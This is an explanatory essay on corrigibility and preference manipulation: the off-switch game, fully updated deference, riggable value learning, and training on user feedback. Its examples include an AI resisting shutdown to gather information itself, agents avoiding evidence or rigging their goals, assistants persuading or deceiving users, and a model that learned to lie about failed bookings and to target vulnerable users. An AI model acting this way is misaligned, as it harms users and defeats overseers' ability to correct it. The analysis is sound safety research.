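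### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. As in an assistance game, the robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility. The robot moves first and has three options.

| The robot's move | If she approves | If she refuses |
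|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person approves when *U* is at least 0 and refuses when it is negative, so deferring to her produces *U* or 0, whichever is greater. The game's main theorem is that deferring is therefore never worse than either of the other moves, and is strictly better than both whenever the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to it being negative.

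The size of the advantage depends on which alternative the robot would otherwise choose.

- Compared with acting, deferring gains P(*U* < 0) × the average loss when *U* is negative.
- Compared with switching itself off, it gains P(*U* > 0) × the average benefit when *U* is positive.

The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these gains, because it would otherwise take the better of the two alternatives. The incentive shrinks as the robot grows more confident, but stays above zero while any real doubt remains.

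The robot's reason to defer depends on a link between the person's choice and what she wants. If the robot thought she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth some fraction of *U*, which is never better than both *U* and 0. The reason also depends on the robot's doubt about *U*. A robot that is certain of *U* finds deferring optimal only if the person never makes a mistake, because any chance that she would stop a good action gives it a reason to disable the switch. An assistant with the object-level goal "give Alice the apple" has this certainty from the start.

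### When a question is worth its cost

Stuart Russell illustrates the theorem with an assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It estimates that her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it proposes the hotel instead, there is a 60% chance she approves, and the booking is worth 30 on average when she does, so deferring is worth 18.

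In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds a second case, in which the range is −10 to 90 and the assistant is 90% sure she would like the hotel.

| | Range −40 to 60 | Range −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |
| Propose and wait, if asking costs 1 | 17 | 39.5 |

The theorem ignores the burden on Alice of being asked. If asking her lowers the payoff by 1, the assistant asks in the first case and books without asking in the second. Before that deduction, deferring gains *L*²/200 for any range 100 wide whose average is positive, where *L* is how far the range extends below zero. This gain equals 1 when *L* is about 14, so the assistant would stop asking once it put the chance of a refusal below about 14%.

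That may be what Alice wants, since she would soon tire of approving every booking. But the worst possible hotel in that example is worth only −14. The assistant should weigh the loss from asking a question against the probability of a bad result multiplied by its size. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000 would justify asking if the loss from asking were 1.

### Agents that avoid information and answers that mislead

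The off-switch theorem resembles a result about the value of information that I. J. Good published in 1967. Someone who learns a fact before choosing can still make the choice she would have made without it, so free information cannot leave her worse off on average. Good's proof assumes that she maximises expected utility and is certain to update her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Neth's first objection is that an AI system may not meet these conditions. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. An agent with imprecise probabilities may also avoid evidence. Exact updating also takes so much computation that a real system could at best approximate it, and a system that knew this might reasonably expect to mishandle what it learned.

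This objection has limited force against the original game. If Alice's answer is perfectly reliable and takes effect automatically, deferring yields the better of *U* and 0, whatever *U* turns out to be. Even a very cautious agent has no reason to turn that down, and it can benefit without updating its beliefs correctly. Neth acknowledges that the objection depends on how one reads the game. It applies when the assistant hears the answer and then decides for itself.

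His second objection is stronger. Alice's answer may not match what she wants, because the assistant mishears her, or because she is lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether or not she would like the hotel. In the second case, deferring is then worth

0.9(1 − *e*) × 45 + 0.1*e* × (−5) = 40.5 − 41*e*.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so the assistant stops deferring when the error rate *e* is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, even if asking carries no penalty. In the first case, deferring is worth 18 − 26*e* and is better than booking until *e* reaches about 31%. The assistant tolerates less error as it becomes more confident. For any error rate above zero, it would act without asking if it were confident enough.

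The 1.2% figure depends on Alice being as likely to misreport a strong preference as a weak one. Under the noisy-choice formula, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used to model a fallible person, most of her mistakes would concern hotels she barely liked or disliked, so they would lose little utility. With the same range of utilities, deferring would then remain better until she was wrong about 8% of the time. The objection still holds, but deferring could remain better despite more ordinary human error than Neth's example suggests.

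Deferring also differs from merely learning Alice's answer, because an assistant that defers has to abide by a refusal. Suppose *e* is 2%. Deferring is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then acting freely would be worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel either way. A refusal would raise its probability that she dislikes the hotel from 10% to about 84%. But booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8, because the hotel is worth 45 on average if she likes it and only −5 if she doesn't. An agent can therefore value information about Alice, ask for her opinion, understand her refusal and book the hotel anyway.

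The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to describe people's preferences correctly in advance, since the robot would always let them correct it. Once answers can mislead, whether the robot accepts a correction depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. The assistant may be right to go ahead if its probabilities are sound, though Neth thinks a good prior is presumably as hard to specify as a good utility function. The harm is small when the choice is a hotel, but Neth also discusses Russell's example of an AI system with a plan that would stop climate change and permanently turn the sky orange. A system confident enough in that plan would carry it out without asking.

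### When obedience costs the user

Sometimes a machine should overrule the person using it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because there is fairly little uncertainty about what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

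In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders and can disobey any of them. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then acts on that estimate. If the second robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as the first. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

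The noisy-choice formula shows how this could happen in Alice's kitchen. Suppose that, from long experience, the assistant is 99.9% sure she wants an apple this afternoon. Suppose also that a *b* of 5 describes her spoken requests, so she says the wrong fruit about 0.7% of the time. She asks for a pear. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants an apple falls only to 0.87, so the assistant brings the apple. If its figures are right, it will please her more often than an obedient assistant would, but if her tastes have changed, it will ignore her even when she asks for what she wants.

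In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more about what the person wanted, until it followed only the orders that were best for them. Less rational people eventually gained more from this selective obedience, but they had to wait longer for the gain because their orders were weaker evidence of what they wanted.

How the robot estimates the want also affects how soon it disobeys. A robot that ignores any prior and picks the want that best explains the orders it has received will obey a first order whenever any other robot of this general kind would, whereas one that starts with an odd prior may reject even that order.

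These results assume that the robot knows which features of the world the person could care about. Suppose the assistant scores fruit only on ripeness and sweetness, and assumes that Alice likes more of both. If she asks for a hard, sour apple because it came from her grandmother's tree, the assistant can't represent any want that would explain the request, so it will treat it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that leaving out features makes a robot disobey too much, while including irrelevant ones makes it more obedient, so they recommend giving it the richer model. They also suggest treating an early inclination to disobey as a warning sign. A robot that uses the best-explanation method should obey nearly every first order, so if it is inclined to disobey early on, its model is probably missing something and it should fall back on obedience. They think machines should eventually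 decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's mistake in the reward function can leave a system with no incentive to defer, even to a shutdown command. If someone had entered the range in the hotel example as 10 to 60 instead of −40 to 60, the assistant would think that Alice was certain to benefit and would interpret any refusal as her error. Carey argues for systems that accept shutdown on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, instead of relying on the whole prior and reward function being right.

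Private information can also discourage deference, even when both the person and the machine are rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a game in which each sees only part of the situation. According to Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, its surprising result is that giving the person more information can make the machine less willing to wait for her, because a proposal conveys information.

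For example, suppose an assistant can book a hotel stay for Alice or ask her first. It has read the hotel's reviews, which make the stay worth 6 or 1 with equal probability. Alice's week will add 3 to that or subtract 3, also with equal probability. The two can communicate only through a proposal and an answer. If Alice doesn't know how her week will go, she approves every proposal, since the stay is worth 3.5 on average, and the assistant loses nothing by always asking. Now suppose she finds out about her week. The assistant then does best to book at once when the reviews are excellent, because the stay will be good in any week, and to ask only when they are mediocre. Alice can take a proposal as a sign of a mediocre hotel and refuse it in a bad week. This is worth 4 on average, compared with 3.5 for always asking.

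The problem disappears here if the assistant can tell Alice what the reviews say, because it can then ask every time and still achieve 4. An assistant that explains its proposals has less reason to bypass her if she can understand and believe the explanation.

### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting her decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers what happens when the robot can learn this another way.

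In the page's example, an AI considers three utility functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, equally likely to be the right one. No outcome does well on all three. The AI begins to optimise *U*₁, sees its programmers move towards the shutdown button, and infers that *U*₁ must be wrong.

Suppose the assistant is planting Alice's orchard and thinks she wants only apple, only pear or only plum trees. An orchard of the right kind is worth 10 to her, one that is half right is worth 5, and one of the wrong kind is worth 0. If Alice switches the assistant off and does the planting herself, she will choose the right trees but work more slowly, so the orchard will be worth 7. The assistant starts planting apple trees and sees her running towards it, so it rules out apples and considers pears and plums equally likely.

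| Option | Expected value to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Carry on planting apple trees | 0 |
| Switch to pear trees | 5 |
| Switch to plum trees | 5 |
| Plant half of each | 5 |
| Let Alice switch it off and plant the trees herself | 7 |
| Prevent the shutdown, find out which trees she wants, then plant them | Nearly 10 |

If only the first five options were available, the assistant would let Alice switch it off, even though she is the worse gardener, because her choice of trees reflects what she wants. With the sixth option, the assistant gets the same knowledge without giving up control.

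This matters even before the assistant has learned anything. If it expects to find out next week which trees Alice wants, it can count the value of the resulting orchard today, and it would lose that value if it were switched off today. So a system that will have no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can may have little reason to defer while it is still uncertain.

The AI defers to people because it thinks their behaviour, which it can observe, reflects the right utility function. A designer might try to remove the sixth option by making the AI believe that it can never observe which function is right. For that to work, the AI would have to believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right function, and then they would have no special knowledge for it to defer to.

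In the orchard example as described, the assistant's refusal to be switched off is good for Alice, because she gets an orchard worth nearly 10 instead of 7. The danger arises when none of the assistant's theories about what she wants is true. Suppose she wants no trees because she loves the existing meadow. The assistant could ask which fruit she prefers, receive an honest answer and destroy the meadow. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the same failure with an AI that is convinced people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks them what colour they like, then kills everyone and makes the paperclips.

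### Replies to the argument

Defenders of uncertainty about utility have replied that the prior is at fault in these examples. If the assistant had given even a small probability to "Alice wants the meadow", seeing her refuse apple, pear and plum trees in turn would have left that as the only explanation. On this view, the argument combines two separate problems, choosing a prior that includes the truth and getting a machine to defer, and only the first remains unsolved.

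Russell makes a similar reply in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He says an AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if somebody had given every other function a probability of zero. A prior that excludes the exactly correct function may also do little harm. If it includes one close enough to secure 99.9% of the value people could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI. Russell adds that staying on to gather information is itself an action. Unless the AI is sure that staying on is harmless, it should propose doing so and wait for an answer, as with any other action.

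Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when it expects that further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He thinks that under any rule for learning human values that anyone can currently state, the AI's estimate at that point would be so wrong that acting on it would destroy everything people value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to correct, but if the programmers left out one line of the rule, the AI would not let them put it back.

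Anyone who blames only the prior, and treats it as a separate problem, concedes most of what the critics claim. People became interested in machines that accept correction because they expected to make mistakes in teaching machines what to value. A method that produces deference only when the teaching would eventually succeed gives no protection against those mistakes.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nothing can correct. The results on inferring wants suggest that it could. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone cannot separate a person's wants from her mistakes. Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error, and that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences in real situations. Neither result shows that the remaining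 errors would be disastrous, and Yudkowsky's confidence that they would be goes beyond the evidence. In his example of a 0.1% error, Russell assumes that a small mistake in the model causes a small loss, which also needs an argument.

The critics' main point therefore still holds. Uncertainty gives an assistant a good reason to consult Alice as long as her answer could change what it does, which may be a very long time if the assistant learns slowly and has modest powers. Uncertainty doesn't protect her against an error in how the assistant interprets her answers, because it interprets her attempts to stop it in the same way. Arbital suggests that a real solution would need an AI that believed its reasoning about its goal would go wrong even after taking that belief into account, but nobody there claims to know how to build one.

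Doubt about something other than the goal may give an AI a reason to let people override it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to weaken people's power to override it, but only if the agent treats the goal as settled and expects an override to correct nothing. An assistant could know exactly what Alice wants and still doubt its own competence. If she stopped it, that might be because she had noticed it was about to plant the right trees in the wrong soil. Its doubt gives it a reason to accept her override only while she can notice mistakes that it would miss.

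The alternative is to reward deference directly. Nayebi proposes a system with five separate utility terms, in order of priority: waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first term gives the system +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. He proves that such a system always defers in the single-round game, regardless of what each side knows or how often the person makes mistakes.

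This avoids Neth's objection about misleading answers, since the system would propose the hotel even if it were almost sure that Alice would refuse by mistake. But it also gives up the benefits of sensible disobedience, and in the single-round version the system asks about everything. If each question lowers Alice's payoff by 1 and the assistant is 95% sure that she wants the apple, asking leaves her 0.5 worse off on average every afternoon. It makes more sense to reserve such a rule for high-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions and let the assistant weigh smaller decisions in the usual way. Nayebi also shows that accepting correction and doing good are independent, because a system that defers perfectly can still do harm if its supervisor approves bad proposals.

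### When language-model agents ask questions

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether agents built on language models ask for missing details at the right time. They cover only the first part of the problem, because an agent that asks good questions might still ignore a refusal.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested agents in an online shopping simulation and a text-based household simulation. He removed details from half of the tasks, so an agent might be told to buy a shirt of unstated colour or to put a mug "somewhere". An agent that asked about one of these tasks received the full original request.

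In earlier methods, agents reported a single number for their confidence. A low number could mean that the task was hard or that the request was unclear, and only an unclear request calls for a question. Matsnev instead prompted the agent to report two numbers at each step, its confidence in its next action and how incomplete the request was. The second ran from 0 (complete) to 1 (critical details missing), and the agent had to ask a question if it was 0.5 or higher.

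In the table, "justified" is the percentage of tasks in which something was missing, out of those where the agent asked a question. "Gaps noticed" is the percentage of incomplete requests that the agent asked about. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks in each simulation.

| Model | Shopping: justified | Shopping: gaps noticed | Shopping: tasks completed | Household: justified | Household: gaps noticed | Household: tasks completed |
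|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 14% | 94% | 48% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55% | 70% | 8% | 59% | 93% | 23% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 19% | 74% | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 6% | 56% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 26% | 4% | 71% | 73% | 28% |

Matsnev combines the first two measures into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high. Asking for a separate number for each kind of doubt raised this score by an average of about 0.28 over the simplest single-number method.

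Half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked about every task would notice every gap and have 50% of its questions justified, for an F1 score of 0.67. The models averaged 0.46 on the shopping tasks, well below that score, and 0.68 on the household tasks, about equal to it. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked about complete requests more often than incomplete ones. The F1 score doesn't account for Alice's time, so it can't show whether the questions were worth asking.

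Having to assess the request may also distract an agent from the task. Across Matsnev's five test sets, the average success rate was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with his, a difference that could be due to chance. On a harder set of website tasks, the success rate was 32.1% with the simplest method and 19.2% with his. In some of the failures, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete but little about what to do. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every test set with every method, which is a problem for any rule that has an agent ask when its confidence is low.

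Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to decide when and what to ask. It watched another agent handle simulated customer-service requests for a shop or an airline, and could ask the customer a question after each of the agent's actions. Its reward was the amount by which the question and answer raised its own log-probability for the customer's true goal. If Alice wanted the pear, and her answer raised the model's probability of this from 0.3 to 0.95, the reward would be ln(0.95/0.3), or about 1.15. The reward was 0 if the model asked nothing, and negative if the exchange lowered the probability of the true goal. The simulated customer revealed details only in response to specific questions, so the model could not succeed by asking "Can you tell me more?"

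They tested it on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with five different models acting as the agent.

| Who asks the questions | Tasks completed | Questions per task | Total steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 | 24.6 |
| An untrained, larger model | 23.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| The trained model | 27.3% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The untrained model asked more than twice as many questions but gained nothing from them. Questions also often failed to help the models that Sikes and Sreedharan tested. As Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that a long exchange fills the agent's record of the conversation with irrelevant material. Too many questions can therefore harm the result as well as annoy the user.

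In the table, the trained model asked about 120 questions per 100 tasks and added 3.7 successes, or roughly one extra success for every 32 questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, it was one for every 11. A customer who wants a flight changed might accept either rate, but Alice would not answer 32 questions to get the right piece of fruit one more time. These estimates are imprecise because one airline task accounts for 2 percentage points of each agent's airline score, and real customers give vaguer answers than simulated ones.

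Missing information caused only a small part of the failures. When Deng and colleagues gave one of the weaker agents the customer's full intentions at the start, its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18%. The trained model's questions helped almost as much, raising the rate to 17.8%.

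## Keeping the system from changing what Alice wants

An assistant told to give Alice what she wants can succeed by changing either what she receives or what she wants. For example, if it keeps asking her whether an apple would do just as well, the questions may lead her to want an apple, which would make its job easier.

### When persuasion pays

Suppose Alice wants the pear, which is still on the tree. Fetching it takes 5 points off the assistant's score, while bringing an apple from the bowl takes off 1. The assistant can also talk her into wanting the apple, which takes off a further 2. As before, the fruit she wants is worth 10 points and the other 0. The result depends on whether the assistant's goal is to bring her whatever she wants, even if that changes (de dicto), or what she wanted when she asked (de re).

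| Plan | De dicto | De re |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the pear | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Bring the apple without persuading her | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Persuade her, then bring the apple | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 | 0 − 1 − 2 = −3 |

On the de dicto reading, the best plan is to persuade Alice to want an apple. The assistant already knows she wants the pear, and understanding her better would only help it persuade her. Persuasion is worthwhile whenever it takes less effort than the 4 units the assistant saves on fetching, so the incentive grows as a system becomes more persuasive. The incentive also grows with the number of days Alice goes on wanting apples. The assistant saves 4 units each afternoon, so it would recover even 100 units of effort spent on persuasion in 25 days.

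The de re reading removes this incentive, but it also makes the assistant ignore Alice's own changes of mind. Suppose she remembers during the afternoon that she had a pear for breakfast, and decides she would rather have the apple. The de re assistant still fetches the pear and counts the result as worth 5. The actual value is −5, because the assistant has spent 5 on a fruit she doesn't want, while the apple would have been worth 9. If the chance of such a change is *c*, the de re assistant loses 14*c* on average compared with an assistant that follows her own changes of mind and causes none. At *c* = 0.3, the loss is 4.2.

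*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows both dangers. A user, also named Alice, asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant bound to her first request would refuse forever. One trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She would then be truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

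### Changing wants, beliefs or signals

The assistant can influence Alice's tastes, her beliefs about the fruit, or only the signals it uses to judge what she wants. If it praises apples until she likes them more than pears, it has changed her tastes. If it falsely tells her that the pears have gone brown, she will ask for the apple, but she still likes pears as much as before and will be annoyed when she sees that they are fine. If it presses the "satisfied" button itself, it changes the signal but leaves her tastes and beliefs as they were.

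Signals are often the easiest of these to alter. Armstrong lists ways an agent that learns its values by asking people questions could get the answers it prefers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or word the question ambiguously. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* makes a similar point: a system rewarded for people's signs of happiness could score higher by forcing or modifying people to show more of them.

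Which kinds of interference raise the assistant's score depends on how somebody has stated the goal.

| Goal | Changing her taste | Deceiving her about the fruit | Faking the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a sign of approval from Alice | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Give her what she wants when the assistant acts | Helps | Helps | Doesn't help |
| Give her what she would then want if informed | Helps | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
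| Give her what she wanted at noon | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

A carefully stated goal can therefore rule out lies and fake signals but still give the system a reason to change Alice's tastes. The table also assumes that the system really has the goal in the left-hand column. Developers can train a system only on signals they can record, so training may favour the goal in the first row even when they instruct the system to pursue the one in the third.

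### Learning a goal without steering the lesson

An agent that is still learning its goal already has some goal, and this can affect what it is willing to learn. In Armstrong's example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people. It could ask which is right, and it already expects the answer to be cakes. If it asks, it will value only cakes and score 1. It chooses not to ask, because its values then stay evenly split and killing three people scores 1.5.

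Alice's assistant could do the same. Suppose it still assigns the apple a probability of 0.7 even though it predicts she would say "pear" if asked. Bringing the apple without asking then scores 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, while asking and then fetching the pear scores 5.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". No action the agent takes may change, on average, the probability it assigns to each set of values. If the agent can predict that the answer will be "cakes", it must already value cakes, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition must hold given any particular fact, as well as on average. Armstrong did not know how to design such an agent, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

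*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea with a child who asks a parent which career to value. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1, and the child accepts whatever the first parent says. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its values by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if no action shifts the average result. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter. This is the case when both parents are certain to agree.

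A game of chess shows why the weaker property isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it wants its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stricter condition rules this out because, if the coin lands heads, the swap changes which goal is right.

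In simulations on a small grid, riggable agents behaved strangely. One could predict with certainty that the mother would say "banker" but walked over to ask her anyway, because only her actual answer could settle its goal. It scored 9.5, when going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. Another could predict with certainty that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them and took the money while its goal was still split between the two careers. It scored 4.9 by that split goal, but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it.

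Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what would have happened without the agent. If someone tells an agent to maximise whatever goal they put in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. If the instruction refers to what they would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For Alice, the goal would be the fruit she would have wanted at four o'clock if the assistant had been off all day. Persuading her is worth −3, as on the de re reading. If she would have stopped wanting pears on her own, the assistant brings the apple.

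This clearly improves on fixing her want at noon, but nobody can observe what Alice would have wanted in an afternoon that didn't happen, so the assistant has to estimate it. The rule also disregards anything she learns from the assistant. Without the assistant, she would never have found out that the apple was wax, so an assistant following the rule would bring her the wax apple. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid rigging, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking", and give up some of their power to correct mistakes later.

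An older proposal by Armstrong keeps that power by compensating the agent whenever its goal changes. Suppose the assistant expects 5 from its present goal, fetching the pear, and would expect 9 after a switch to apples. When the switch happens, adding a constant of −4 brings its expectation back to 5. If persuading Alice to switch lowered that by 2, the assistant would be left with 3, so it doesn't persuade her. It also has no reason to resist a real change of mind. But it has no reason to find out what she wants either, or to keep the mechanism for changing its goal working. It would give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present goal.

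### Ignoring value gained through influence

Another approach lets the assistant affect Alice but gives it no credit for the results. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. People's political beliefs are an example. Few of us would trust a company to write down which beliefs its software should encourage, so the paper tries to remove the incentive to encourage any.

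The method traces the routes by which an action leads to reward and counts only those that don't pass through the delicate part. In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but somebody is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent trained by this method scores each plan as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, it does take the short way. (A sensible designer would presumably add a reward for pulling them out.)

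In the fruit example, the assistant scores the persuasion plan as though Alice still wanted the pear. The plan is worth −3, so the assistant fetches the pear. If Alice changes her mind on her own, the assistant can use her new preference the next time it plans, which avoids the main drawback of the de re reading.

However, removing the incentive doesn't stop the influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people became more interested in whatever they were shown. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and it didn't meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an assistant that happens to bring apples most days may give Alice a taste for them, even if it gains nothing by doing so. The method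 is safe only if unintended influence does little harm, a condition the researchers call stability and consider hard to prove.

To discount the assistant's influence, the designer must also specify how Alice's wants would otherwise have developed. The designer could simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule of thumb about how tastes change, or treat her present wants as fixed. When effects build up over several steps, experiments alone can't separate the routes, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

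### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues include influence in their model, whereas Farquhar and colleagues treat it as something to ignore. An ordinary decision problem uses one reward function to score every action. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's actions can change that state.

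In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and rates seeing them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates seeing more of them at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of his ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, converting him is the best plan for any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average reward afterward can exceed the best average available without it.

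A short planning horizon rules out slow campaigns to change what Alice wants, but it can encourage quick tricks. Clickbait, for example, gains attention now and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should score the assistant.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
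|---|---|
| Alice's at each moment | Making her easier to please raises the score |
| Alice's at the end | Her earlier objections carry no weight, so almost any influence can pay |
| Alice's at the start | The assistant may lock her into old wants, or leave her later self miserable |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | It can't help her improve on them, and some influence can still pay |
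| Alice's at each moment, if the assistant leaves their natural course unchanged | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Alice's now, ignoring the future | Quick tricks still pay, and the assistant is less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody must choose it, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| All she could come to have, if each prefers the plan to inaction | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

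Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first row of this table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the second row when people judge a response after reading it, because the response may already have flattered or misled them.

The third row is the de re reading, which surprisingly still gives the system a reason to influence people, even though its target is fixed. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. An assistant that serves his present ambition will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because this is what he originally wanted. Fixing the target removes the incentive to make Derek want something easier to satisfy, but the assistant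 still has an incentive to change him when that helps achieve what he first wanted.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call a plan unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the assistant could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. They then look for a plan in this set such that no other plan in the set is rated higher by some versions and lower by none. This allows influence, such as teaching, that every version agrees is good.

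In Alice's kitchen, the rule has the odd result that the assistant may not bring her the pear she wants, because a version of her who may never exist would object. The assistant could make Alice want the apple instead, so the actual Alice and this possible Alice both get a veto. Bringing the pear is worth 5 to the actual Alice and −5 to the possible one. Bringing the apple is worth −1 to the actual Alice and 9 to the possible one. Each plan leaves one of them worse off than if the assistant did nothing, so the rule forbids both. But it allows the assistant to toss a coin to choose the fruit, because that is worth 2 on average to each of them.

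The problem is general because each rule has to give some version of Alice authority over the others. If the later version has it, the assistant can gain by shaping her. If the earlier one has it, Alice can't learn, and if every version has it, they veto nearly everything. These results come from small invented examples, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the assistant knows all of Alice's possible preferences and how they change, so better information about her wouldn't remove the conflict. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wants change without having a theory of how to do it.

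### Training on users' feedback

Companies can collect thumbs up and thumbs down from users for free, so they have a reason to train models on this feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. They repeatedly trained it on whether simulated users liked its replies, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

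In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes, instead of giving users this false belief, it tried to change what they wanted, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, people talked about temptations such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

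Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in this second setting responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from personal details in their conversations and behaved well with the other 98%. It scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

Adding safety examples to the training data was a weak safeguard. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

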